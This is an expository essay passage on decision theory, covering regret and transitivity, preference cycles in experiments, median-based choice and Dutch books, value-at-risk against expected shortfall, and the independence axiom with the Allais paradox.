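Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved that this doesn't depend on adding up the feelings. They allowed the person to evaluate the whole list of possible feelings and their probabilities in any continuous way. As long as preferences are complete and continuous, and the person prefers getting more to getting less, regret-based preferences are transitive only if they are expected-utility preferences. (The median of a difference jumps as probabilities change, so it falls outside the continuity condition, but Gambles A, B and C already show that it can cycle.)

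Proposition 1 of the 2011 paper, the first step in proving its main theorem, needs a correction. According to the proposition, anyone with transitive, continuous, regret-based preferences is indifferent between options with the same distribution. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found two cases where this is false. In the first, the person doesn't find any option at least as good as any other, or even as good as itself. Transitivity then holds trivially, because there are no two preferences to chain together. In the second, the person finds each option as good as itself but can't compare it with any other. Both cases violate completeness, which the theorem assumes but the proposition doesn't, so neither is a counterexample to the theorem.

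The theorem applies when people compare payoffs state by state, which is less natural for unrelated gambles. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) gives the example of a gambler who loses at roulette and wishes they had played craps. The gambler compares the loss with the game of craps as a whole, not with a particular roll of dice that they never saw. When regret works like this, some people can have transitive preferences without maximising expected utility. One group satisfies betweenness, a weaker condition than the independence axiom. If they like X at least as much as Y, they rank any lottery that gives them X or Y at random somewhere between the two.

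Regret of this second kind can still be intransitive, and the paper includes an example. The transitive cases work because the person's regret depends on the rejected lottery only through its certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would find just as good. Bikhchandani and Segal proved that transitivity requires this, so each lottery again has a single number attached to it.

### What would have happened otherwise

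Medical statisticians have encountered the same problem when applying the principle of doing no harm. On one definition, a treatment harms a patient if that patient would have done better with the alternative. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) applies this definition to three hypothetical ways of managing latent tuberculosis, with outcomes numbered from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

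| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 (death) with chance 1/6, 4 (still latent) with chance 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 (extensively drug-resistant) with chance 1/2, 5 (cured, with side effects) with chance 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 (multidrug-resistant) with chance 5/6, 6 (cured, no side effects) with chance 1/6 |

A trial can show how many patients in each group do well, but not how a particular patient would have done in the other group, so we can calculate only a range for the number who benefit. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between one half and two-thirds of patients better off. The range is the same for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms will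 move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment. If we use the outcome numbers as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, because this can't produce cycles.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend utilities that depend on what would have happened otherwise. They include this information in the description of the outcome, so "the patient died and would have lived without the drug" is a different outcome from "the patient died and would have died anyway". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also holds for these fuller descriptions, so someone who maximises the expected value of such a utility can't have cyclic preferences over them.

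Cycles can reappear when someone goes back to ranking the treatments by their actual outcomes. Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In the *menu-dependent* way, each comparison takes account only of the options on offer at the time, which can produce cycles. Their example uses three dice with faces 2, 4, 9; 1, 6, 8; and 3, 5, 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. They also restate the 2011 regret theorem for this case. Cycles are ruled out for all lotteries, however correlated, only if the part of the utility that reflects what would have happened is the same whichever option the person picks. That part then cancels out of every comparison.

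In the *context-dependent* way, the person fixes the full set of lotteries in advance and evaluates each one against all the others. The resulting ranking can't cycle, because each option gets a single score. For example, we could score each of Gambles A, B and C by the expected number of the other two that it beats. A scores 2/3 + 4/9 = 10/9, B scores 1, and C scores 8/9, so the order is A, B, C. Without B in the set, A would score 4/9 and C would score 5/9, so C would rank above A. The ranking of two options can therefore depend on a third that the person isn't choosing. As Koch and colleagues show, ranking options this way can also violate the independence axiom.

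Sawant and Stensrud are right that comparing treatments in pairs by the number of people harmed can produce a cycle, and Koch and colleagues are right that caring about harm doesn't make someone's preferences incoherent. But the fuller descriptions avoid incoherence partly by making transitivity easier to satisfy. "Strong antibiotics when the alternative was nothing" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak antibiotics" count as different options. A doctor can then prefer the first to no treatment, and weak antibiotics to the second, without having to prefer weak antibiotics to no treatment. The doctor's preferences over the descriptions are transitive, but the doctor still has to choose one of the three treatments, and needs something like the context-dependent method to do it.

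### Cycles in experiments

Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, describe an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which a significant number of people had preferences that formed a cycle. The experiment had three states, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. One option paid 18 in the first state and nothing otherwise, another paid 8 in the first two states and nothing in the third, and the last paid 4 in every state. These people preferred the 18 to the sure 4, the sure 4 to the 8, and the 8 to the 18.

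Later researchers explained many such results as mistakes or as effects of how the experimenters displayed the options. By 2018 most researchers thought that very few people had genuinely cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna thought that earlier experiments had used the wrong lotteries, and designed new ones guided by the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. They gave 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries. The students chose between each pair in a set twice, with other tasks in between, and were paid according to one of their choices.

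Cycles were most common in a set of lotteries with the same structure as Gambles A, B and C. One lottery paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, another paid £10 for sure, and the third paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. In the first round 59% of the students had a cycle, and in the second 60% did; 85 students had one at least once. Across the ten sets based on the paradox, about 26% of responses were cyclic, compared with 6% for a more conventional control set.

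Carelessness does not easily explain these cycles. Students who answered every question by tossing a coin would produce cycles only 25% of the time. The 51 students who changed their answers least between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6. For the set of lotteries that produced the most cycles, 31 students gave the same three answers in both rounds, and 26 of them gave answers that formed a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna also considered whether people might switch at random between several transitive rankings. Such switching would produce some cycles, but not as many as 60%, and this explanation also failed tests based on what the students chose when they saw all three lotteries together.

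The set that produced 60% was atypical. It had already been identified in a pilot study, where 19 of 27 people gave cyclic answers. When the researchers raised the £15 lottery's lower payoff from £3 to £5, and changed the £27 lottery to pay £30 or £3, cycles fell from 119 out of 200 to 42.

Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction from what the median difference predicts. Someone choosing the probable winner would take the £15 lottery over the sure £10, the £10 over the £27 lottery, and the £27 lottery over the £15 one. The most common pattern was the reverse in all three choices. Over the ten sets, reverse cycles outnumbered probable-winner cycles by 19 to 7. So the experiment is good evidence that people compare lotteries in pairs, but not that they choose the one more likely to pay more.

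Butler and Pogrebna think that people look mainly at the amounts of money when one option is certain, and mainly at the probabilities when both are risky. The students' choices from all three lotteries fit this account. They preferred the £27 lottery to the sure £10 in 129 of 200 direct choices, but in 97 of those cases they ranked the £10 higher once the £15 lottery was also available.

The probable-winner pattern does appear when people compare options feature by feature. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a 1954 study in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. One was the most intelligent but plain, another was the richest but only fairly intelligent, and the third was very good-looking but poor, with intelligence between that of the other two. Seventeen students made choices that formed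 a cycle, and in each pair all 17 preferred the partner who was ahead on two of the three qualities. The other 45 ranked the partners without a cycle, 21 of them by intelligence.

These experiments used small sums or imaginary choices, and Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that the results carry over to larger ones. The gap between $8 and nothing may feel like more than the gap between $8 and $4 plus the gap between $4 and nothing, because people hardly notice the smaller gaps. This is harder to believe of $8,000, $4,000 and nothing. People also think more carefully about investments and insurance than about gambles in a laboratory. But regret theory has to be changed to allow cycles only when the sums are small. Bikhchandani and Segal proved that in the original version, where people add up their feelings weighted by probability, anyone who has one cycle also has cycles among options that are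 very close together and among options that are very far apart.

### Whether a cycle can be reasonable

In 1972 the statistician Colin Blyth argued that people need not avoid such cycles. He imagined three runners whose times vary so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Someone betting on a race between any two of them should back the usual winner, so their choices across the three possible races would form a cycle.

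Bar-Hillel and Margalit think Blyth is plainly right about the runners, and that any other pattern of bets would be a mistake. They also explain why nobody could exploit the bettor with a money pump. Suppose the bettor has backed A in a race against B, and a seller offers to change the bet to C for a small fee. The bettor will refuse, because C isn't running. The seller could offer to change the race as well. If A has a 55% chance of beating B, B a 60% chance of beating C, and C a 65% chance of beating A, the bettor might pay to back C against A instead. But the bettor will then stop trading, because that is the best bet available.

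In Blyth's second example, someone knows that apple pie is usually tastier than blueberry, blueberry usually tastier than cherry, and cherry usually tastier than apple. If they prefer the usually tastier pie in each pair, their preferences form a cycle. In another version, a diner who always picks apple over cherry notices one day that there is also blueberry, and switches to cherry because it is the most likely of the three to be the tastiest. John Pratt, replying to Blyth, thought such cases counted against the diner's criterion and not against the axioms. He wrote that the paradoxes "simply expose the weaknesses in superficially plausible preference criteria".

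Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth in principle that people have a right to maximise whatever they like. But they doubt that anyone choosing a pie aims simply to get the best one on the tray. Most people would rather eat a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. They think this aim makes more sense where people care about their relative position, such as someone who would rather be the best-dressed person in a shabby crowd than wear better clothes in a smarter one.

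The two examples differ in what the person receives. A bettor's prize depends on who else is running, so backing A against B and backing A against C are different bets. The bettor ranks these bets by their chance of winning, and that ranking has no cycle. A cycle appears only if we describe each bet by the runner backed and leave out the opponent. The choices of Blyth's bettor are therefore defensible, but they give no reason to reject transitivity.

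Someone who keeps the payoff of Gamble A, B or C is in the diner's position, since the payoff is worth the same whatever the rejected gamble would have paid. Pratt's reply is more convincing here. A person who chooses by the median difference needs to explain why doing better than the rejected gamble matters so much, and the size of the difference so little. Regret might be an answer for some people. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that regret can make a cycle reasonable, but add that people who can train themselves to feel less of it may end up with better outcomes.

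They also suggest a more modest use for pairwise rules. Options X, Y and Z offer the same payoffs with the same chances, so a rule that scores each one separately gives no grounds for choosing between them. A committee that has to justify its decision might prefer a majority vote to drawing lots, even at the risk of a cycle. That is a sensible way to settle a tie, but winning the vote doesn't make Y better than X. Someone who thought it did would pay a little to exchange X for Y, then Y for Z, and then Z for X, ending up with the original option and less money.

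## Judging bets one at a time: medians and sure losses

Someone who trades X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X is swapping whole options, but people more often add a new bet to the ones they already have. If they judge each new bet by its own median instead of the median of their total holdings, they can end up in a cycle. The two bets on the same die roll in the 2015 LessWrong exchange are an example.

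| Roll | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −$5 | +$1 | −$4 |
| 3 or 4 | +$1 | +$1 | +$2 |
| 5 or 6 | +$1 | −$5 | −$4 |
| Median | +$1 | +$1 | −$4 |
| Mean | −$1 | −$1 | −$2 |

Suppose an agent judges each trade separately, by its median. It pays 10 cents for bet 1, which has a median of +$1, and then 10 cents for bet 2 for the same reason. Someone then offers to take both bets back for another 10 cents. Giving up the pair saves the agent $4 on four of the six rolls and costs it $2 on the other two, so the median gain is $4 and the agent pays. It ends up with no bets, as it started, but 30 cents poorer.

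In terms of total holdings, the agent preferred bet 1 to nothing, both bets to bet 1, and nothing to both bets. It judged each trade by the median of the difference between what it would hold after the trade and what it held before. Its choices also depend on how a seller packages the trades. The agent would have refused the two bets as a package, and once it had both, it would have refused to give up bet 2 alone, because that would cost it $1 on four rolls out of six.

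For an agent that judges its total holdings by their median, holding neither bet scores 0, either bet alone scores +$1, and both together score −$4. The agent buys whichever bet comes first and declines the other, so there is no cycle. (It would also decline a second copy of bet 1 on a separate roll, because the chance of losing at least one of the two is 5/9 and the median is again −$4.) But it still ends up with a bet that loses a dollar on average.

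### Why medians don't add

The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, however the bets are related, but the median of a sum can be lower or higher than the sum of the medians. The medians of the two die bets add up to +$2, while the median of the pair is −$4. If the agent were offered the opposite side of each bet, each would have a median of −$1 and the pair a median of +$4, so the agent would turn down both bets separately but pay to take them together.

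Medians do add when holdings rise and fall together. Two copies of bet 1 on the same roll have a median of +$2, twice the median of one. Statisticians call holdings comonotonic when one never goes up as the other goes down. Imamura and Kato (2025) prove in *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* that uncertain amounts with finite means must be comonotonic if, at every level, the quantile of their total is no higher than the sum of their separate quantiles. The quantiles then add exactly.

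A bet's mean is the average of all its quantiles, and the mean of a combined bet is the sum of the separate bets' means. So if the combined bet's quantile is below the sum of the separate bets' quantiles at some levels, it must be above that sum at others. The die bets illustrate this.

| Level t | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Sum of the two | Quantile of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | −$5 | −$5 | −$10 | −$4 |
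| 1/3 to 2/3 | +$1 | +$1 | +$2 | −$4 |
| Above 2/3 | +$1 | +$1 | +$2 | +$2 |

The pair is $6 better than the sum in the lowest third and $6 worse in the middle third, which contains the median. Someone who judged each bet by its 0.25-quantile would make the opposite mistake and think the pair worse than it is.

### Three tickets and a sure loss

The agent lost money on the die bets because it paid to undo its own purchases. A Dutch book can make it lose money even if it never undoes a trade. Suppose three tickets each pay $1 on the same roll of a die, one if it shows 1 or 2, another if it shows 3 or 4, and the last if it shows 5 or 6. Each ticket has a two-thirds chance of paying nothing, so its median value is 0, and an agent that judges each ticket separately by its median will sell it for a cent. The agent collects three cents for all three tickets and has to pay $1 on whichever one wins,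 so it loses 97 cents whatever the die shows.

An agent that judges its total holdings stops after one sale.

| Tickets sold | Agent's total | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One | +1 cent (chance 2/3) or −99 cents (1/3) | +1 cent |
| Two | +2 cents (chance 1/3) or −98 cents (2/3) | −98 cents |
| Three | −97 cents for certain | −97 cents |

After selling one ticket, the agent would want more than $1 for a second, although no ticket can pay more than $1. If someone paid that, the agent would sell the last ticket for any positive amount, because the sale would raise the chance of paying out $1 from two-thirds to certainty and leave the median payout unchanged. So its minimum prices for the three tickets are $0, $1 and $0. These add up to $1, which is exactly what the three tickets pay out together, even though each price looks absurd on its own.

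This agent can't be led into a sure loss by any set of bets if it learns nothing about the results between offers. It starts with a score of 0 and accepts a bet only if doing so doesn't lower its score, so its score never falls below 0. A set of bets that lost money whatever happened would put its score below 0. The same argument applies to any quantile, and to any other score that is lower for a sure loss than for no bets at all.

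### De Finetti's theorem

The general result goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) traces the modern theory of asset prices to his 1931 paper on subjective probability. Suppose an agent posts a price for every bet and agrees to buy or sell any amount at that price. By de Finetti's theorem, the agent is safe from a Dutch book exactly when its prices are linear and each price lies within the range of what the bet can pay. Linear means that p(aX + bY) = a·p(X) + b·p(Y), so the price of a package is the sum of the prices of its parts, and doubling the stakes doubles the price.

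If the agent prices X and Y separately at more than the package of both, an opponent can sell it X and Y and buy back the package. The payoffs cancel, and the agent loses the difference in price. If the agent prices the package higher, the opponent reverses the trades. Moniri, in *de Finetti Theorem*, derives linearity from combinations of trades like these. Conversely, linear prices within the right range are average payoffs under some set of probabilities. Under those probabilities, every combination of trades has an average gain of zero, so none can lose in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this converse, for prices of simple bets on whether something is true, to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

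An agent that uses medians as prices fails the test. It values a ticket that pays $1 on any roll from 1 to 4 at $1, but it values the ticket for 1 or 2 and the ticket for 3 or 4 at nothing. An opponent can sell it the wide ticket for 99 cents and buy the two narrow ones from it for a cent each. The two narrow tickets together pay the same as the wide one, so the agent is again down 97 cents. Frank Ramsey thought it absurd for a choice to depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls this divided-mind inconsistency and thinks that it is the real fault a Dutch book exposes, and that the lost money only makes it vivid.

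People who maximise expected utility can make the same mistake. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their wealth, and they own nothing except three tickets, one of which is certain to pay $90. If they judge each ticket as if it were all they had, they value it at $10, because it has a one-third chance of paying $90 and one-third of √90 is √10. If they sold each ticket for a little over $10, they would exchange a certain $90 for about $30. Someone with the same utility function who considered the tickets together would refuse. Both mistakes come from pricing bets separately when their values don't add.

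So the theorem constrains a list of prices at which someone will trade separate bets in any combination, but not how they rank whole positions. If an agent judges its total holdings, the price it puts on a ticket depends on what it already has.

Armendt discusses a version of this objection that the philosopher Frederic Schick had pressed. A person has $2, bus fare is $1 and a cab costs $6. They would gladly risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a 6, or make the same bet on a 5, but they won't take both bets, because losing both would mean walking home. This is consistent, although the separate bets are worth more than the pair. Armendt replies that such examples measure value in dollars when the person cares about getting home. Even with a better measure of value, the usual reason for denying that values add is that large losses hurt disproportionately. Anyone who thinks so should also change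 their odds when the stakes double. But people who use bets to measure belief already assume that the odds stay the same, at least within some range of stakes, so the objection is to that assumption.

This reply doesn't work against the median. Doubling every payoff doubles the median, so a median maximiser's odds don't depend on the stakes. Its values still don't add, because it values the wide ticket more than the sum of its values for the two narrow ones. Armendt concedes that assuming constant odds doesn't rule out a gap in this direction, and that the only likely motive for it would be the higher chance of winning. A median maximiser has that motive, since a two-thirds chance is above one half and a one-third chance isn't. It may be a poor motive, but it doesn't involve valuing the same holdings in two ways.

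### Value-at-risk

Banks use quantiles to measure how much they might lose. The 95% value-at-risk of a position is the smallest amount such that the chance of losing more is at most 5%. Fadina and colleagues describe it as the dominant risk measure in banking and insurance over the previous two decades. Like the median, value-at-risk can make two positions look safer when they are judged separately than when they are combined.

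*Historical risk measures on stock market indices and energy markets* (2011) gives an example with independent loans that each have a 4% chance of default. A bank can make one loan of $2 million or two of $1 million each. If a default costs the bank the whole loan, the figures are as follows.

| | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing $2 million | 95% value-at-risk | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
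|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $2 million loan | 4% | 4% | $0 | $1.6 million |
| Two $1 million loans | 7.84% | 0.16% | $1 million | $1.03 million |

Each of the smaller loans has a value-at-risk of $0 on its own, but the pair has a value-at-risk of $1 million. A bank minimising value-at-risk would put all its money into the single loan, even though this makes a $2 million loss 25 times as likely. The mistake can grow with the size of the bank. If 20 trading desks each held one such $1 million loan, every desk would report a value-at-risk of $0, but the chance of at least one default would be about 56%.

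*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* has an example closer to the die bets, with two bonds that never default together. It attributes the error to the separate figures, which understate the risk of each bond. The $0 figure for each loan is misleading in the same way, since the loan might lose everything. The $1 million figure for the pair reasonably reflects the risk.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a good risk measure should have. One of them, subadditivity, requires that the risk of a combined position never exceed the sum of the separate risks. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) questions the underlying idea that a merger creates no extra risk, citing Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch as a counterexample. *Value at risk and the diversification dogma* (2016) counts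 the failure of subadditivity as an advantage, because it can reveal a harmful combination. *Subadditivity re–examined* finds, from theory and simulations, that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications. Imamura and Kato note that this holds for normally distributed losses at any level from one half upwards. But value-at-risk can fail to be subadditive for loans that usually lose nothing and occasionally lose everything, so a bank can't rely on the property there.

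Regulators have been moving towards expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases (the table's last column). It is an average of quantiles and is always subadditive. The BIS, which publishes the international banking standards, included the change in rules dated January 2023. In March 2026 US agencies proposed replacing value-at-risk in their own market-risk rules, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), on the grounds that expected shortfall accounts better for extreme losses. The US rules were still pending in November, as Perera (2026) reported in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*. Expected shortfall isn't additive, however. The separate figures for the two $1 million loans add up to $1.6 million, but the figure for the pair is only $1.03 million. Adding up the desks' figures can therefore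 overstate a bank's total risk but never understate it.

### What judging totals requires

An agent that judges its total holdings has to know what they are. Someone who maximises expected dollars can price a ticket by looking only at the ticket. Someone with a curved utility function needs to know how rich they are, but for small bets a rough idea is usually enough. It may not be enough for a median maximiser, for whom selling one ticket raised the lowest price they would accept for the next from nothing to $1.

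Whether an agent using the median rule accepts a bet also depends on its unrelated holdings. An agent with a fixed income of $50 accepts bet 1, which raises its median from $50 to $51. Suppose instead that its income is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, whatever the die shows. Bet 1 then lowers its median from $50 to $49, so the agent declines. This change of −$1 equals the bet's mean payoff. When other uncertainties are large and smoothly spread, a small bet moves the median by roughly its mean payoff, and the median rule begins to behave like the expected utility rule it was meant to replace. Armstrong likewise found that a median maximiser who judges many choices together takes almost the same precautions as a utility maximiser.

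The agent also has to anticipate bets that nobody has offered yet. Suppose it buys bet 1 and can't sell it, and someone then offers an improved bet 2 that wins $3 instead of $1. The improved bet has a median of +$3 alone but −$2 when combined with bet 1, so the agent has to turn it down and would have done better to skip bet 1 and wait. In 2015, the median's defender wanted the agent to plan all its future choices at once, and another commenter objected that this would take omniscience. A real agent would have to work from estimates, and a mistake about a single other ticket could throw off its price for the next one by the full dollar.

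## The independence axiom: what the median violates and what it keeps

The price a median maximiser would pay for a ticket depends on which other tickets it holds. Expected utility theory allows this, because bets held together pay out together. The independence axiom concerns outcomes of which only one can happen. Suppose a person prefers bet 1 to doing nothing, then learns that, whichever they choose, they may lose $5 instead of getting the result of their choice. Under expected utility theory their preference must stay the same, but under the median rule it can reverse.

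### What the axiom requires

Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, illustrate the axiom with a coin toss. Under the axiom, someone prefers X to Y if and only if they prefer "X on heads, Z on tails" to "Y on heads, Z on tails".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list the independence axiom among their axioms. HET Website's *The Early Debates* credits it to Jacob Marschak (1950) and Paul Samuelson (1952), who proposed it independently. Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 that the original axioms implied it.

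The axiom makes preferences linear in probabilities, so moving some probability from one outcome to another is worth the same whatever the rest of the lottery contains. The person in the earlier example was indifferent between a sure 3 and a 60% chance of 5 (otherwise 1). Independence lets us swap one for the other inside any lottery, so a 10% chance of 3 is as good as a 6% chance of 5 plus a 4% chance of 1. Moving ten percentage points from the payoff of 1 to the payoff of 3 is therefore always worth as much as moving six points from 1 to 5.

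If there are only three possible payoffs, we can draw each lottery as a point on a graph, with the chance of the worst payoff on one axis and the chance of the best on the other. If X and Y are equally good, setting Z to Y in the axiom shows that every mixture of X and Y is equally good too, so the points a person ranks equally form straight lines. Mixing X and Y with a third lottery moves the line between them without turning it, so the lines are also parallel. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) contrasts independence with the weaker betweenness axiom, which requires the lines to be straight but not necessarily parallel.

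Two other ideas have confusingly similar names. Gambles A, B and C are *statistically* independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is about which options are available. In Kenneth Arrow's version, a group's preferences among the available options should depend only on its members' preferences among those options. One form of Borda's voting rule violates this by awarding points for places in a ranking of all possible candidates, so the winner can change when voters change their minds about someone who isn't standing. The corresponding condition for one person is that their preference between Gambles A and C shouldn't depend on whether B is available. The median rule satisfies this condition because it scores each gamble on its own, but it violates the independence axiom, which is about the outcomes inside a lottery.

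### How a shared risk reverses the median's preference

Bet 1 has a median of +$1, so a median maximiser prefers it to doing nothing. Now suppose the agent has a one-third chance of losing $5 whatever it chooses, and otherwise gets its chosen option.

| | Chance of −$5 | Chance of $0 | Chance of +$1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | +$1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2/3 chance of bet 1, otherwise lose $5 | 5/9 | 0 | 4/9 | −$5 |
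| 2/3 chance of nothing, otherwise lose $5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | $0 |

The agent would now rather have nothing than bet 1, although the added risk is the same in both cases. The critic of the median gave this example in the 2015 exchange.

The shared risk changes which part of the original lottery contains the median. If the agent gets its chosen lottery with chance p and otherwise something worse than any of that lottery's payoffs, the median of the mixture is the lottery's quantile at level (p − 1/2)/p. For p = 2/3, this is the 0.25-quantile. If the alternative is better than any of the payoffs, the level is 1/(2p), which is 0.75 for the same p. Someone who ranks Gambles A, B and C by their medians therefore has three different rankings, depending on whether there is no shared risk, a worse alternative or a better one.

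| Median payoff | Gamble alone | With a 1/3 chance of 0 instead | With a 1/3 chance of 10 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gamble B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamble C | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Order | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |

Each order is transitive. But a possible disaster makes the person choose cautiously among the gambles, and a possible windfall makes them choose boldly, even though neither is related to the gambles.

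If the shared risk is more likely than not, the person stops caring about the choice. Suppose they have a 51% chance of losing $5. Their median result is −$5 whether the other 49% brings the same loss or a million dollars, so they wouldn't pay a cent for the million-dollar version.

### Betweenness survives, but continuity doesn't

The median does keep part of what independence requires, because the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of the two lotteries in it. If m is the lower of the two medians and n the higher, each lottery has at least an even chance of paying n or less. The mixture's chance of doing so is a weighted average of theirs, so it is also at least one half, and the mixture's median is no higher than n. For any amount below m, each lottery has less than an even chance of paying that amount or less, so the mixture does too, and its median is no lower than m.

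It follows that a median maximiser never prefers a coin toss between two options to the better of the two. Also, if two lotteries have the same median, every mixture of them has that median too. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (2014) describes the second property in financial terms: mixing two equally risky positions leaves the risk unchanged.

*Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) notes that all quantiles share the property. Any statistic that is the best forecast under some penalty for errors must also have it, because a forecast's expected penalty for a mixture of X and Y is a weighted average of its expected penalties for X and for Y. A forecast that minimises both of these also minimises their average. Manski's interpretation of quantiles as best forecasts therefore implies the property.

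Armstrong's average of several quantiles doesn't have this property. For example, if the rule averages the 0.25-quantile, the median and the 0.75-quantile, gambles A and C both score 3. A fair coin toss between them pays 1, 2, 4 or 5 with chances 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. Its three quantiles are 2, 2 and 4, which average 2⅔. Someone using this rule would be indifferent between A and C but would pay to avoid letting a coin toss decide between them.

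The usual betweenness axiom is stricter than the property we proved for the median. *A simple proof of the representation theorem for betweenness preferences* (2024) requires that if X is strictly better than Y, any mixture of the two is strictly worse than X and strictly better than Y. The median violates this version because a gamble with a 75% chance of 3 and a 25% chance of 1 has a median of 3, so a median maximiser likes it as much as a sure 3.

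The median also violates continuity, which the 2015 exchange overlooked. A median maximiser prefers a sure 3 to a sure 2, and a sure 2 to a sure 1. Continuity requires some mixture of the 3 and the 1 to be exactly as good as the 2. But the mixture's median is 1 if the chance of getting 1 is at least one half, and 3 otherwise. It is never 2. (If we took the midpoint of the median interval instead, an even mixture would have a median of 2, but no mixture would have a median of 2.5.)

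The median's violation of continuity has practical consequences, though economists often treat continuity as a technicality. It explains why the most the family would pay for fire insurance jumped from nothing to almost the full value of the house when the risk reached 50%. Someone could accept every objection to independence and still find this jump unreasonable.

### Rules that satisfy one axiom without the other

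The median rule is transitive but violates independence. A rule can also satisfy independence and produce cycles, or fail on both counts.

| | Transitive | Can produce cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies independence | Expected utility | Majority vote of three expected-utility maximisers |
| Violates independence | Median | Choosing the option more likely to be better |

Suppose a committee's three members give outcomes a, b and c the utilities 2, 1, 0 (first member), 0, 2, 1 (second) and 1, 0, 2 (third). These utilities give the rankings in Condorcet's paradox, so majority voting produces a cycle. But the committee's preferences satisfy independence. Each member maximises expected utility, so mixing both options with the same third lottery never changes anyone's vote, and therefore never changes the result.

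Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, proved that we can describe all preferences satisfying independence in a similar way, as the decisions of imaginary expected-utility maximisers grouped into coalitions. X is at least as good as Y if every coalition has at least one member who thinks so. For the committee above, the coalitions are the three possible pairs of members. If the preferences are also complete and continuous, strict cycles are impossible exactly when we can choose the coalitions so that one member belongs to all of them. That member has a veto, because the group strictly prefers X to Y only if everyone in some coalition does.

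The rule of choosing the option that is more likely to be better produces a cycle among Gambles A, B and C, and it also violates independence. We can show the violation by comparing an even mixture of A and C with an even mixture of B and C. There are four equally likely pairings, and for each we can subtract the first mixture's chance of losing from its chance of winning.

| First mixture gives | Second mixture gives | Chance of winning minus chance of losing |
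|---|---|---|
| A | B | +1/3 |
| A | C | −1/9 |
| C | B | −1/3 |
| C | C | 0 |

The average is −1/36. So the person prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A.

This calculation assumes that a separate coin decides each mixture. If a single coin decides both, and C pays the same amount in each, the mixtures always tie on tails and the one containing A wins. The rule therefore satisfies a different condition, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same results outside some event, only what happens within the event should affect the choice. The independence axiom applies to probability distributions, so whether the mixtures share a coin makes no difference to it.

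Brandl and Brandt argue that a cycle needn't leave someone without a best choice if they can also choose at random. None of the three gambles beats a mixture that picks A with chance 3/7, B with chance 1/7 and C with chance 3/7. Each gamble is exactly as likely to do worse than the mixture as to do better. The person needs a lottery to have an acceptable choice, but an expected-utility maximiser never does, because by independence a mixture can't be better than its best component.

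### The Allais paradox

The best-known objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has two separate choices, and we can describe both using a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
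| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. But within each choice the two options pay the same on tickets 12–100, and the payoffs on tickets 1–11 are the same in both choices. By independence, a person should therefore take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. No utility function fits the common pattern, because choosing the sure million implies that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), while taking the riskier option in the second choice implies that it is less.

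Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, found that across five studies from the 1960s and 1970s, people chose inconsistently with expected utility in 27% to 61% of cases, mostly 27% to 42%. So the pattern is common, but the encyclopedia's "most people" may be too strong. Those who depart from expected utility nearly always do so in the direction Allais described.

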